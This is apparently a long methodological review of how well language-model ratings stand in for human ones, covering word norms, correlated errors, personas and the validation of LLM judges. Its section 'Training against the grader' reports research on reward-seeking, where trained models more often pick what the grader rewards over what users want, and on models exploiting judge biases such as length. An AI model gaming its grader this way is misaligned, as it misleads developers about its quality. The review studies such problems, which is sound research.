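A small study suggests that the missing responses also change the average. *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) asked three models for three associations to each of 20 very pleasant and 20 very unpleasant Slovene words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses overlapped with people's by 23 percent, Llama 3.3's by 18 percent, and those of GaMS, a model with extra training in Slovene, by 14 percent. The overlap between two groups of people is usually below 40 percent, so these figures are better than they seem.

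They then looked up the valence of the responses, on a scale from 0 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant):

| Responses from | Pleasant cues | Unpleasant cues |
|---|---|---|
| People | .73 | .37 |
| Claude | .78 | .29 |
| Llama | .78 | .29 |
| GaMS | .71 | .25 |

All three models answered unpleasant words with more unpleasant responses than people did. Vintar and Javoršek suggest this is because people often answer with an antonym and models almost never do. An antonym usually has the opposite valence, so it pulls the human average towards the middle. People also gave personal or absurd answers, such as one person's response to *death*, *why are bananas yellow*.

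With 40 cues, the differences between models mean little. The prompt also asked what a word "reminds you of", which may discourage antonyms. But if the explanation is right, a researcher who used model associations to measure how people feel about a word would tend to overestimate the feeling. Asking the model more times would not help if it never gives the missing kind of answer.

### Why repeated calls are not independent raters

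Averaging many people's ratings works because their individual errors partly cancel out. Calls to the same model share much of their error. Suppose that each answer has an error with a variance of 1, and that the errors of any two answers to the same item correlate at ρ. The average of N answers then has an error variance of

(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With n independent answers it would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent answers:

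n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the errors in any two calls have a correlation (ρ) of .8, 100 calls are equivalent to 100/(1 + 99 × .8), or about 1.25, independent answers. The limit for any number of calls is 1/.8, which is also 1.25. Each error can be treated as the sum of a part with a variance of .8 that recurs in every call and a part with a variance of .2 that changes. Averaging 100 calls reduces the variance of the changing part to .002 but leaves the recurring part as it was. The average is therefore a very precise estimate of what the model tends to answer, which may differ from what people answer.

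A correlation of .8 is realistic for at least some tasks. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had each of seven models judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On the set of items where half the answers were correct, the correlations ranged from .50 to .93, so ten calls were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At the median correlation across all their tests, a researcher who treated the ten calls as independent would calculate a standard error about 2.7 times too small. Word ratings may have different correlations, so a researcher would need to measure them for each task.

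Using several models instead of one helps, but less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at .39 on average, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × .39), or about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Shared difficulty explained only a small part of this overlap in errors.

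### One model's habits

The recurring part of a model's error has more than one source. A model might rate all words too high, or it might have its own consistent view of particular words. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated the two using 74.9 million ratings from ten models. The models rated over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as arousal and concreteness, five times each. The analysis splits every rating into an overall mean plus four parts:

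rating = mean + consensus + bias + idiosyncrasy + noise

Suppose that the models' ratings average 5 over all words and 6.5 for *storm*. The consensus part for *storm* is then +1.5. If one model's ratings average 0.4 points higher than the others' across all words, that is its bias, and we would expect it to rate *storm* 6.9. If its five ratings of *storm* average 6.1 instead, the difference of −0.8 is its idiosyncrasy for that word, and the scatter of the five ratings around 6.1 is noise.

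Consensus accounted for 32 percent of the variance on average and idiosyncrasy for 17 percent. Idiosyncrasy was lowest for valence (5 percent) and higher for arousal (23 percent) and for how masculine or feminine a word seems (34 percent). When Kriegmair and Wulff ran the same analysis on data simulated without any idiosyncrasy, it accounted for less than 0.04 percent. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 scales than from another model's deviations, so each model has a consistent profile, somewhat like an individual person.

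Subtracting a constant can remove bias, and averaging repeated calls to one model reduces noise. Neither affects idiosyncrasy, so a researcher who switched models would change which words were rated exciting or feminine, even after adjusting both sets of ratings to the same mean. Averaging over models would reduce idiosyncrasy, but their consensus may differ from human opinion. The ten models' average correlations with human norms ranged from only .48 to .67.

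Asking a model the same question repeatedly still helped slightly. Averaging five answers at a temperature of 1 gave a correlation with human ratings .03 higher than a single answer at a temperature of 0, and this held for every model. Part of the gain may come simply from breaking ties between words.

### When consistent answers are wrong

Similar answers across repeated calls can make a wrong answer look reliable. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues demonstrated this with 30 descriptions of moral and immoral acts from earlier studies. They changed a word or two in each to give it a very different meaning, then randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, ten times each.

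| Change in the description | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| campaigning to free *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Rewording the descriptions changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points per description, but changed those of GPT-4o-mini (labeled GPT-4 in Schröder and colleagues' results) by only 0.42. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's was .99 for the original descriptions and .53 for the reworded ones.

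Variation across the ten calls did not reveal the model's error. For the shaved elder, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.17, which gives their mean a standard error of about 0.05, yet that mean was 4.3 points away from the human mean.

Reaching the correlation of .99 also required only telling good acts from bad. People's average ratings of the original descriptions were all either below −1.9 or above +2.3, so a rater who gave every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would also have reached .99. The reworded acts were less clear-cut, so they tested finer judgements.

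The other models reacted more to the changes in wording, but still less than people did. GPT-3.5 moved by 0.75 points and Llama 3.1 by 1.18. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, moved by 1.25. Its correlation with people on the reworded items was .61, no better than Llama 3.1's .64.

Some of the rewordings were bizarre, such as closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and experiments rarely contain such items. Newer models may also handle them better. Schröder and colleagues conclude that psychologists should not use models as participants at all, but the data support a narrower conclusion. A model that closely matches people on familiar items won't necessarily match them on new ones, and researchers can't tell from its consistency which items it gets wrong.

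### Estimating a mean and estimating a spread

Whether a model's lack of variety matters depends on what a researcher wants to estimate. For a word's mean valence, a model that gave exactly the human mean every time would be ideal. But such a model would be useless for an association norm or a study of how much people disagree, where the differences between people are the data, because its answers would not vary.

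The spread also affects which differences between means count as statistically reliable in an experiment. People's ratings of the shaved elder had a standard deviation of 2.26. With 187 people in each of two conditions and the same spread in both, the means have to differ by more than about 0.46 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. If a researcher replaced the people with 187 model calls per condition and the standard deviation was 0.17, a difference of about 0.03 would be enough, so almost any change in wording could produce a statistically significant effect.

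To stand in for many people, a model would have to match who gives which answer as well as the overall spread. Suppose that everyone under 40 rates a word 3 and everyone over 40 rates it 7, with equal numbers of each. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. A model that answers 3 or 7 at random matches both figures, but its answers are unrelated to age. They also aren't correlated across words in the way that one person's answers are. Raising the temperature can add only this kind of random spread.

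A model can still reproduce some tendencies that people share. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026) reanalysed free associations from people and models. People and all the models gave responses with more masculine associations when the cue was abstract, although the task did not mention gender.

Models are better at showing that such a tendency exists than at showing how large it is. Abramski and colleagues used their spreading-activation method to test how strongly each network links words like *woman* and *man* with stereotypical adjectives. All the networks showed the stereotypes, but for feminine adjectives the effect was .69 for people, .67 for Haiku, .32 for Mistral and .15 for Llama 3. For masculine adjectives, Llama 3 had the largest effect and Mistral the smallest.

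### Can personas recover the differences between groups?

If a model answers like one typical person, one remedy is to prompt it to take on many different personas, such as a 33-year-old woman with a master's degree. Researchers widely use this method, called persona prompting, to simulate survey respondents.

Xiao and colleagues did this for every call. The models reproduced differences between men and women in how varied their associations were, but mostly missed the differences between education groups. Among people, those with a bachelor's degree gave more varied responses than those who had only finished high school, by 0.31 bits of entropy. The gap was 0.05 bits for GPT-4o and not reliably different from zero for Llama. People with a bachelor's degree also gave more varied responses than people with a master's, and neither model reproduced this.

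The differences between the human groups may be partly an artefact, because the groups may have differed in size and entropy tends to rise with the number of answers. The study also didn't include calls without a persona for comparison, so it can't show how much the personas added.

Demographic details may be too weak to recreate individual differences. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites regressions by Hu and Collier in which such details usually explained less than 10 percent of the variance in people's answers in a range of language tasks. Suppose that ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 2, and so a variance of 4, and that demographics explain 10 percent of that variance. The groups' averages then have a standard deviation of √0.4, or about 0.6, while ratings within a group have a standard deviation of √3.6, or about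 1.9. Even a model that gave every persona its group's exact average would produce less than a third of the real spread.

Personas could still help to estimate differences between groups, but the evidence is mixed. According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), early work found that GPT-3, when given demographic profiles, reproduced the direction of several contrasts in American political attitudes. Later work found that simulated samples could match human means and still differ in marginal effects, meaning how much an answer changes with a characteristic such as age. Such samples might be acceptable to a pollster who needs one national average, but not for a study of why groups differ, because that study measures marginal effects.

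In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) compared simulated answers with a large set of real answers from Americans. Personas did not clearly improve accuracy overall, and in many cases they significantly reduced it. Most questions hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in a few questions and in underrepresented groups, so an average over all questions would hide them.

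One possible reason is that asking a model to adopt a persona can elicit a stereotype. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that assigning personas can amplify stereotypes and toxic language, and that the way a prompt describes a person changes the answers. The model may then exaggerate how a group differs from others and leave out most of the variation within it.

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes that personas help most where people's answers vary widely. A persona gives the model information about who is answering, which it needs when people disagree. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the model's default is already the best guess and a persona can only lead it away. This is plausible, but to apply it a researcher has to know how much people disagree about a question, and the models' own answers are a poor guide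 to that. The risk of using personas is greatest for small groups, where they did the most damage in Taday Morocho's study and where researchers usually have the fewest human answers to check against.

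## Does agreement with humans validate a language model as a judge of AI outputs?

AI developers need to compare thousands of answers from their systems. Having people read them all is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model, called an LLM judge. Researchers usually justify using one by showing that its scores agree with people's on a sample of answers, the same kind of evidence used for word ratings.

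### How a judge works

A judge can score answers one at a time. Its prompt contains the user's request, the answer and a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as whether a summary is faithful to the article. The judge scores the answer on each criterion, often from 1 to 5, or ticks items off a checklist. A judge can also compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one.

Asking a judge to choose the better of two answers avoids the problem of what a rating of 4 means, but the order of the answers can affect the choice. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapped the two answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. The smallest judge they tested changed its verdict in 32 percent of cases. MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge, changed its verdict in 14.7 percent.

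To validate a judge, researchers have people label some of the same answers. For scores they usually report a correlation. For categories they report the percentage of matching labels, or Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a language model judge labeled whether chatbot responses contained violations listed in a rubric. The judge's labels matched people's in 86.7 percent of comparisons, with a κ of .71. These figures imply that chance would produce about 54 percent agreement, since (.867 − .54)/(1 − .54) = .71. People agreed with each other slightly more often, in 88.9 percent of comparisons, with a κ of .76.

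### Tasks on which judges match people

Other recent studies report similar results. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges scored language models' attempts to discover scientific laws, and five experts labelled a sample. *DeepSurvey* (2026) tested a judge on automatically written literature surveys by having it replace one member of a human panel. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge and human experts compared pairs of reports written by automated research systems.

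| What was judged | Measure | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric violations in chatbot responses | κ | .71 | .76 |
| Scientific laws: memorisation | κ | .77 | .62 to .88 |
| Scientific laws: validity | κ | .82 | .82 to .91 |
| Scientific laws: structure | κ with partial credit for near misses | .84 | .74 to .90 |
| Literature surveys | κ of the whole panel | .64 | .66 |
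| Pairs of research reports | matching choices | 68% | 58% |

These are good results, and they cover tasks that need some expertise. The last one is much less certain than the others because it is based on only ten pairs of reports, and its 95 percent confidence interval is 54 to 80 percent.

The evidence from medicine is broader. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts in 66 to 96 percent of cases, with a median of 83 percent. The result can depend heavily on the human standard used. One judge scored 83 percent when it had to match at least one expert, but only 51 percent when it had to match the majority.

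A language model can be a better substitute for experts than lay raters are. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared ratings of chatbots' emotional support on three qualities, such as how soothing a response was. Two language models agreed with the average of two experts' ratings at a κ of .63 to .72, while the average of lay raters' ratings reached .41 to .53.

The same study warns against comparing these figures with the agreement between two individual experts, because an average is less noisy than a single person's ratings. One can calculate how much this matters. If any two raters correlate at *r*, one more rater of the same quality should correlate with the average of *n* raters at

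*r* / √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts' ratings correlated with each other at only .158 on average, and the judge's ratings correlated much more strongly with the experts' mean rating. But a seventeenth expert's ratings should correlate with that mean at .158/√(.158 + .842/16), or about .34, so the judge must exceed .34, not .158, to do better than an ordinary expert. The alternative annotator test turns this kind of comparison into a formal rule.

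Agreement with humans on one criterion also doesn't guarantee agreement on another. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had judges score AI agents' explanations of how parts of a neural network work. κ was .75 and .86 on two measures of the final explanations, but only .48 on whether the agents had sound plans for checking their explanations. People also agreed less with one another on that question.

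Agreement varies similarly on legal tasks. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a language model's scores for AI-written appeal judgments correlated with experts' scores at .77 for consistency of the verdict but at .45 for consistency of the facts. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), three models judged whether extracted passages adequately explained a court's decision. Their agreement with a legal expert was no better than fair in most tests, and the estimates, based on only 30 documents, were too uncertain to rely on.

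### Each new model writes new answers

A substitute for human ratings that works well for most common words this year will probably still work next year, because the words and their meanings will have hardly changed. But AI outputs change with every new model. A judge that caught the mistakes in last year's answers may miss subtler ones in this year's, so researchers have to keep checking it on new answers.

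The judges also change, and newer or larger ones aren't always better. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive releases of MiniMax. The second-smallest Qwen3 model did reliably better than the smallest on LLMBar, where accuracy rose from .463, slightly worse than guessing, to .617. It also did reliably better on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. No other step up in size or release brought a reliable improvement on any of the four data sets. The best judge also varied by data set.

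This makes scores from different years hard to compare. If a company replaces its judge and its chatbot's score rises by five points, the chatbot may have improved, or the new judge may be more lenient. Having both judges score the same old answers would help separate these explanations.

### Averages and single answers

Word norms are averages, but an LLM judge often has to judge a single answer, such as when deciding whether to block it or how much to reward it during training. Agreement on averages can be much higher than agreement on single answers.

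In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 answers from 25 language models to 20 realistic requests. Three language models rated the answers on five traits, but none rated answers from its own company's models. A group of 151 people also rated 300 of the answers.

The correlation between people's and judges' ratings of single answers ranged from .14 for deference (following instructions as given and withholding judgement) to .60 for guardedness (caution and refusal). When Contreras averaged the ratings of each model's answers, the correlations rose to between .38 and .78.

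Averaging over answers cancels part of the error, just as averaging over raters does. Each model had about 12 answers in the sample. Suppose that ratings of single answers correlate at .20, that this comes entirely from differences between models, and that all errors are independent. The Spearman–Brown formula, extended from two halves to 12 answers, then gives the correlation between the averages:

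(12 × .20) / (1 + 11 × .20) = .75

A judge could therefore rank the 25 models quite well and still be poor at telling which of two answers from the same model is better. And if a judge is biased against one model's style, it will mark down all of that model's answers, so averaging the scores won't stop it from ranking that model too low.

Some of the disagreement on single answers is noise in the human ratings. The average human rating of an answer had a reliability of .43 for guardedness and .20 for deference. Correcting for this noise raises the correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings from .60 to about .91 (.60/√.43) for guardedness, and from .14 to about .31 (.14/√.20) for deference. The judges came close to people's shared view of how cautious an answer was, but not of how deferential it was. All these figures may be somewhat too high, because Contreras chose the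 300 answers partly to cover the full range of the judges' scores.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, found a similar difference on another task. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. The judge's scores reflected the broad differences between the models but often differed from people's scores on particular excerpts, especially when the meaning was not literal. Han and colleagues recommend using judges to rule out weak models, not to replace human judgement.

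### Training against the grader

Language models often learn from the scores their answers receive, whereas nobody chose the word *thunderstorm* to please the people who rate it. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader can be an LLM judge, and the model can learn to exploit any mistake that judge makes consistently.

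In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested whether training teaches models to pursue the grader's approval. This is hard to measure because graders usually reward what users want. If researchers convince a model that its grader rewards a certain style of code and the model starts using it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too.

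The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on synthetic documents to teach them that the grader would reward one thing and that users or developers wanted another. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward.

A simple example shows why this matters for validation. Suppose that a judge's score equals an answer's quality plus .75 times its length, and that quality and length are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. The score then correlates with quality at

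1 / √(1 + .75²) = 1/1.25 = .80

Now suppose training makes every answer two standard deviations longer without improving any of them. The judge's average score rises by 1.5 points. If researchers validate the judge again on the new answers alone, they will still get a correlation of .80, because all the answers became longer by the same amount. But the judge's scores will wrongly show a large improvement over the old answers.

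Length is a realistic example. In Contreras's study, the judges' ratings of each model's wordiness correlated at .87 with its average word count, while people's ratings correlated at .44. People evidently meant something more by wordiness than the number of words. Yang and colleagues found that adding stock padding to answers affected judges' choices, though much less often for the stronger judges.

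### Does the verdict change when it should?

Most tests of bias check that a judge's verdict stays the same when only the style of an answer changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a good judge's verdict should also change when the substance changes. They measure both invariance, the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and responsiveness, the share of substantive edits that change it. A judge that gave every answer the same score would have an invariance of 1 and a responsiveness of 0.

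They tested this on judgments of whether scientific claims go further than the evidence allows. In the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in older patients", replacing "older patients" with "all patients" widens the claim's scope. Deleting "may" makes the claim stronger without widening it. Either edit can turn a justified claim into an unjustified one.

One language model made the edits and a second checked them. Three people, who didn't know which sentence was the original, then decided whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. Any two of them agreed on about 85 percent of the 478 sentence pairs. Chen and colleagues kept 246 of the 288 substantive edits and 96 of the 190 harmless ones. The seven judges came from different model families than the two models that prepared the edits.

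| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier (*some* to *all*) | yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to another field | yes | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the finding | yes | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a general fact | yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier (*substantially*) | yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge (*may*) | yes | 21.0% |
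| Reorder the clauses | no | 8.4% |
| Use a more formal style | no | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | no | 2.9% |

The judges averaged .945 on invariance but only .319 on responsiveness. The most responsive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored .561, and Llama 4 Scout scored .093. All seven judges detected wider claims better than stronger ones (.383 versus .262 on average), though the difference was tiny for Llama 4 Scout. A model trained against such a judge could drop many hedges without losing points.

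The low responsiveness partly reflects how Chen and colleagues converted the judges' graded scores into decisions. They chose cut-offs that kept each judge's invariance at .90 or higher. Less strict cut-offs would have caught more of the substantive edits but also produced more false alarms. The high invariance is also somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to drop both kinds of harmless edit that lengthened a sentence. The human annotators disagreed about whether those edits changed the sentence's meaning. The .945 therefore doesn't cover length, one of the best-known sources of bias in judges.

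It is also unclear how widely the result applies. The study covers four domains but doesn't name them, and its edits all concern overclaiming in scientific sentences. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. The abstract says that telling a model to be accurate has opposite effects on the scope and strength of its claims, but the study lists this as a prediction that its researchers have not yet measured.

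### Labels that reward style

Chen and colleagues also examined the public data sets that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of letters, which indicate very little about an answer's quality. In four sets of paired answers, the classifiers picked the preferred answer in 55 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

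The lowest figure was for RM-Bench (54.7 percent), which varies the style of good and bad answers by design. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 both came to 62.4 percent. RewardBench was designed to stop judges from succeeding by choosing the longer answer, but choosing the shorter one was right 59.7 percent of the time. The highest figure, 67.4 percent, was for human votes in MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations.

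A judge that matched 67 percent of the MT-Bench votes would thus do no better than a classifier that uses only surface features. If people matched the votes 80 percent of the time (an invented figure), a judge that did as well as people would beat the classifier by only 13 percentage points, and only that margin would suggest that it responds to anything beyond surface features. Agreement well above the classifier's score is still evidence that it does, and the classifier's success doesn't prove that judges rely on style. People may also partly prefer answers for their length or formatting. If so, the votes accurately record what people like but are a poor standard for judging quality.

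Checking one automated measure against another is riskier still. Contreras also asked the 25 models to describe their own behaviour. On responsiveness to the user, these self-descriptions correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. A researcher who had only the judges' ratings would have concluded that the models described themselves fairly accurately. However, the difference between the two correlations was barely statistically significant, and Contreras did not correct for testing several traits.

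### Three statistics that can mislead

Some researchers assess judges with reliability statistics from classical test theory, the framework behind the split-half method. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that three of these statistics can reflect the answers or the checklist more than the judge. All three are attractive because they don't require correct labels.

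Zhu constructed short answers to science questions so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 answers and got 4.72 percent of the items wrong. Zhu calculated each statistic twice, once from the model's verdicts and once from the correct ones. In this table, an answer passes if it satisfies at least five of the ten items.

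| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | .522 | .523 |
| Dependability index | .600 | .543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | .812 | .781 |
| Pass–fail decisions that were actually right | .928 | 1 |

KR-20 measures whether answers that satisfy one checklist item tend to satisfy the others. The correct verdicts on any two items correlated at only .098 on average, so ten items give a value of about

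(10 × .098) / (1 + 9 × .098) = .52

This calculation does not depend on the judge. In Zhu's simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A low value may therefore mean only that the answers were all about equally good.

The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so even a scorer that never makes a mistake gets only .543 here. The index is easy to confuse with the probability of a correct decision, because both run from 0 to 1 and depend on the pass mark.

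Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten items as a sample from a much larger set and estimates the probability that the decision would match one based on the whole set. This is useful to an examiner who wants to know whether a student would pass with other questions, but it doesn't show whether the judge applied these ten items correctly.

Researchers can learn about the judge itself only by using correct labels or by varying the judge or its prompt. Here the labels showed that the judge was lenient. It accepted 10.4 percent of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1 percent of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few items might fix much of the problem. Other judges will have other error rates, but the three statistics would still measure the wrong things.

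### Separating the judge from the answers

Item response theory, which examiners use to separate students' ability from the difficulty of the questions, offers a way to vary the prompt and measure the effect. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven judges four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. Their model estimates the probability that an answer of quality θ receives a score of at least *k*:

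P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_*k*)))

Here β_*k* is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring *k* or higher, and α is how sharply the scores respond to quality. An answer's quality, θ, is the same under every version of the prompt, but α and β can change. If a typing error in the prompt changes them much, the judge's scores depend on details of wording that should not matter.

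Choi and colleagues set standards for a judge's consistency across prompts and for its reliability, and no judge met both on every criterion. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4o met both standards for relevance, factual consistency and fluency, but its coherence ratings varied too much with the wording of the prompt.

Their reliability measure is the variance in estimated quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to uncertainty in the estimates. They take a value below .7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that the value also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. For example, if the variance due to uncertainty is .2, reliability is .80 when estimated quality has a variance of .8 but .50 when it has a variance of .2, even though the judge is equally precise in both cases.

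High reliability doesn't show that a judge measures what people measure, either. On image-quality tasks, the judges' reliability was between .80 and .96, yet their scores barely correlated with people's. On the text tasks, scores for single items correlated with people's at about .2 to .5.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used a related model to ask whether people and judges find the same cases difficult. They analysed 1,600 news summaries that eight people and 17 fairly small open-weight models had rated on four criteria. Their model predicts ratings from the odds of giving one score instead of the score below it:

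log odds = quality of the summary − strictness of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for the higher score

The average distance between the predicted and actual ratings shows how hard a case was to rate consistently. If the model predicts that three raters will each give a 4, and they give 2, 5 and 5, the average distance is (2 + 1 + 1)/3, or 1.33.

Using only the three human experts and the seven largest judges, the rank correlation between people's and judges' estimates of quality was .69. For how hard each case was, it was only .09. Some of that gap must be noise, since a difficulty score based on three people is unreliable. But there was also a clear pattern by criterion in the full data. Cong and colleagues counted a case as hard if its distance was above the median for that group of raters:

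| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article's facts | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

A developer might want to save money by letting a judge handle the easy cases and sending only the hard ones to people. These results suggest that people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide for dividing the cases, because the judges' ratings were least predictable on many of the factual checks that people find straightforward. Cong and colleagues could partly predict such cases from features of the summary and the article, so a developer could use those features to choose which cases people should check.

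## How many human ratings are still needed, and how should they be used?

Researchers usually collect human labels to check how well a model agrees with people. They can also use these labels to correct the final result, because a sample rated by both people and the model shows how far the model is off and in which direction.

### What a validation study can support

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) compare these two uses of human data in research where language models stand in for participants. They call the usual practice heuristic validation, in which a researcher shows that a model reproduces human results in one setting and then trusts it in a related setting that has no human data.

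They accept this for exploratory work, such as finding faults in a questionnaire or choosing which experiments to run on people, because the later human study can expose the model's mistakes. Even then, a high rate of reproducing human effects can mislead, because a model that finds effects almost everywhere will reproduce most of the real ones. In a comparison they cite of 156 published experiments, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people.

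Hullman and colleagues argue that heuristic validation isn't enough for research meant to confirm a hypothesis. To substitute a model for people without correction, a researcher would have to know that the model's training text did not contain the test items and that its errors are unrelated to the variables under study.

Memorisation from the training text is the easier problem to handle. If the researcher lists every item of interest and draws the test items from that list at random, memorised items will be about as common in the sample as in the whole list. The measured accuracy is then a fair estimate for that list, though not for items outside it. For example, a psychologist who needs ratings for 10,000 words could have people rate a random 300 of them.

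The errors are harder to deal with because they can bias a comparison even when they average zero. Suppose that two groups of the same size give the same average answer, but a model's answers are .05 too high for one group and .05 too low for the other. The model's average error is zero, yet its answers differ by .10 between the groups. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels with 90 percent accuracy produced a regression coefficient that was off by about 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. To rule out such bias, a researcher would have to compare human and model labels across every variable in the analysis, which requires the same human labels as correcting it.

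High agreement does not remove the risk of false positives. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated experiments with no real difference between conditions and ran ordinary significance tests on the scores of biased judges. For ratings on a short scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between .80 and .90 on most measures, a range researchers often describe as almost perfect. For pass–fail labels, higher agreement did reduce false positives, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37 percent at a κ of .81.

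In an invented example, two AI systems are equally good, and a judge's scores match people's exactly, except that the judge favours one system by a tenth of a standard deviation. The judge's scores will correlate with people's at about .999. With 1,000 answers from each system, the difference between the two means has a standard error of √(2/1000), or .045, so the false difference is 2.2 standard errors. The difference will be statistically significant about 61 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. A noisier judge with the same bias would agree less with people but produce fewer false positives, because the noise would partly hide the bias.

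### Can a model replace one more rater?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, start from a practical choice. A researcher who needs more labels can hire another person or use a model. To decide, at least three people label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items, and the model labels it too. The test has five steps:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, measure how well that person's label matches the other people's labels, and how well the model's label does. For categories, this is the share of the others who chose the same label. For ratings, it is the typical distance from theirs.
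2. Count how often the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is reliably higher than the person's share minus a cost allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every person, and correct for running several tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, ω, which is the share of people against whom the model won. The model passes if ω is at least .5.

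The cost allowance lets a researcher accept slightly worse labels from a model because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of .2 when the people are experts, .15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and .1 for crowd workers.

The size of the allowance can decide the result. In an invented example with 100 items, the model's rating is closer to the other raters' on 15, the left-out person's is closer on 20, and the two tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model's share is .80 and the person's is .85. The person leads by .05, with a standard error of about .06. With an allowance of .2, that lead is 2.5 standard errors below the limit and the model wins, but with an allowance of .1, it is less than one standard error below and the model does not win.

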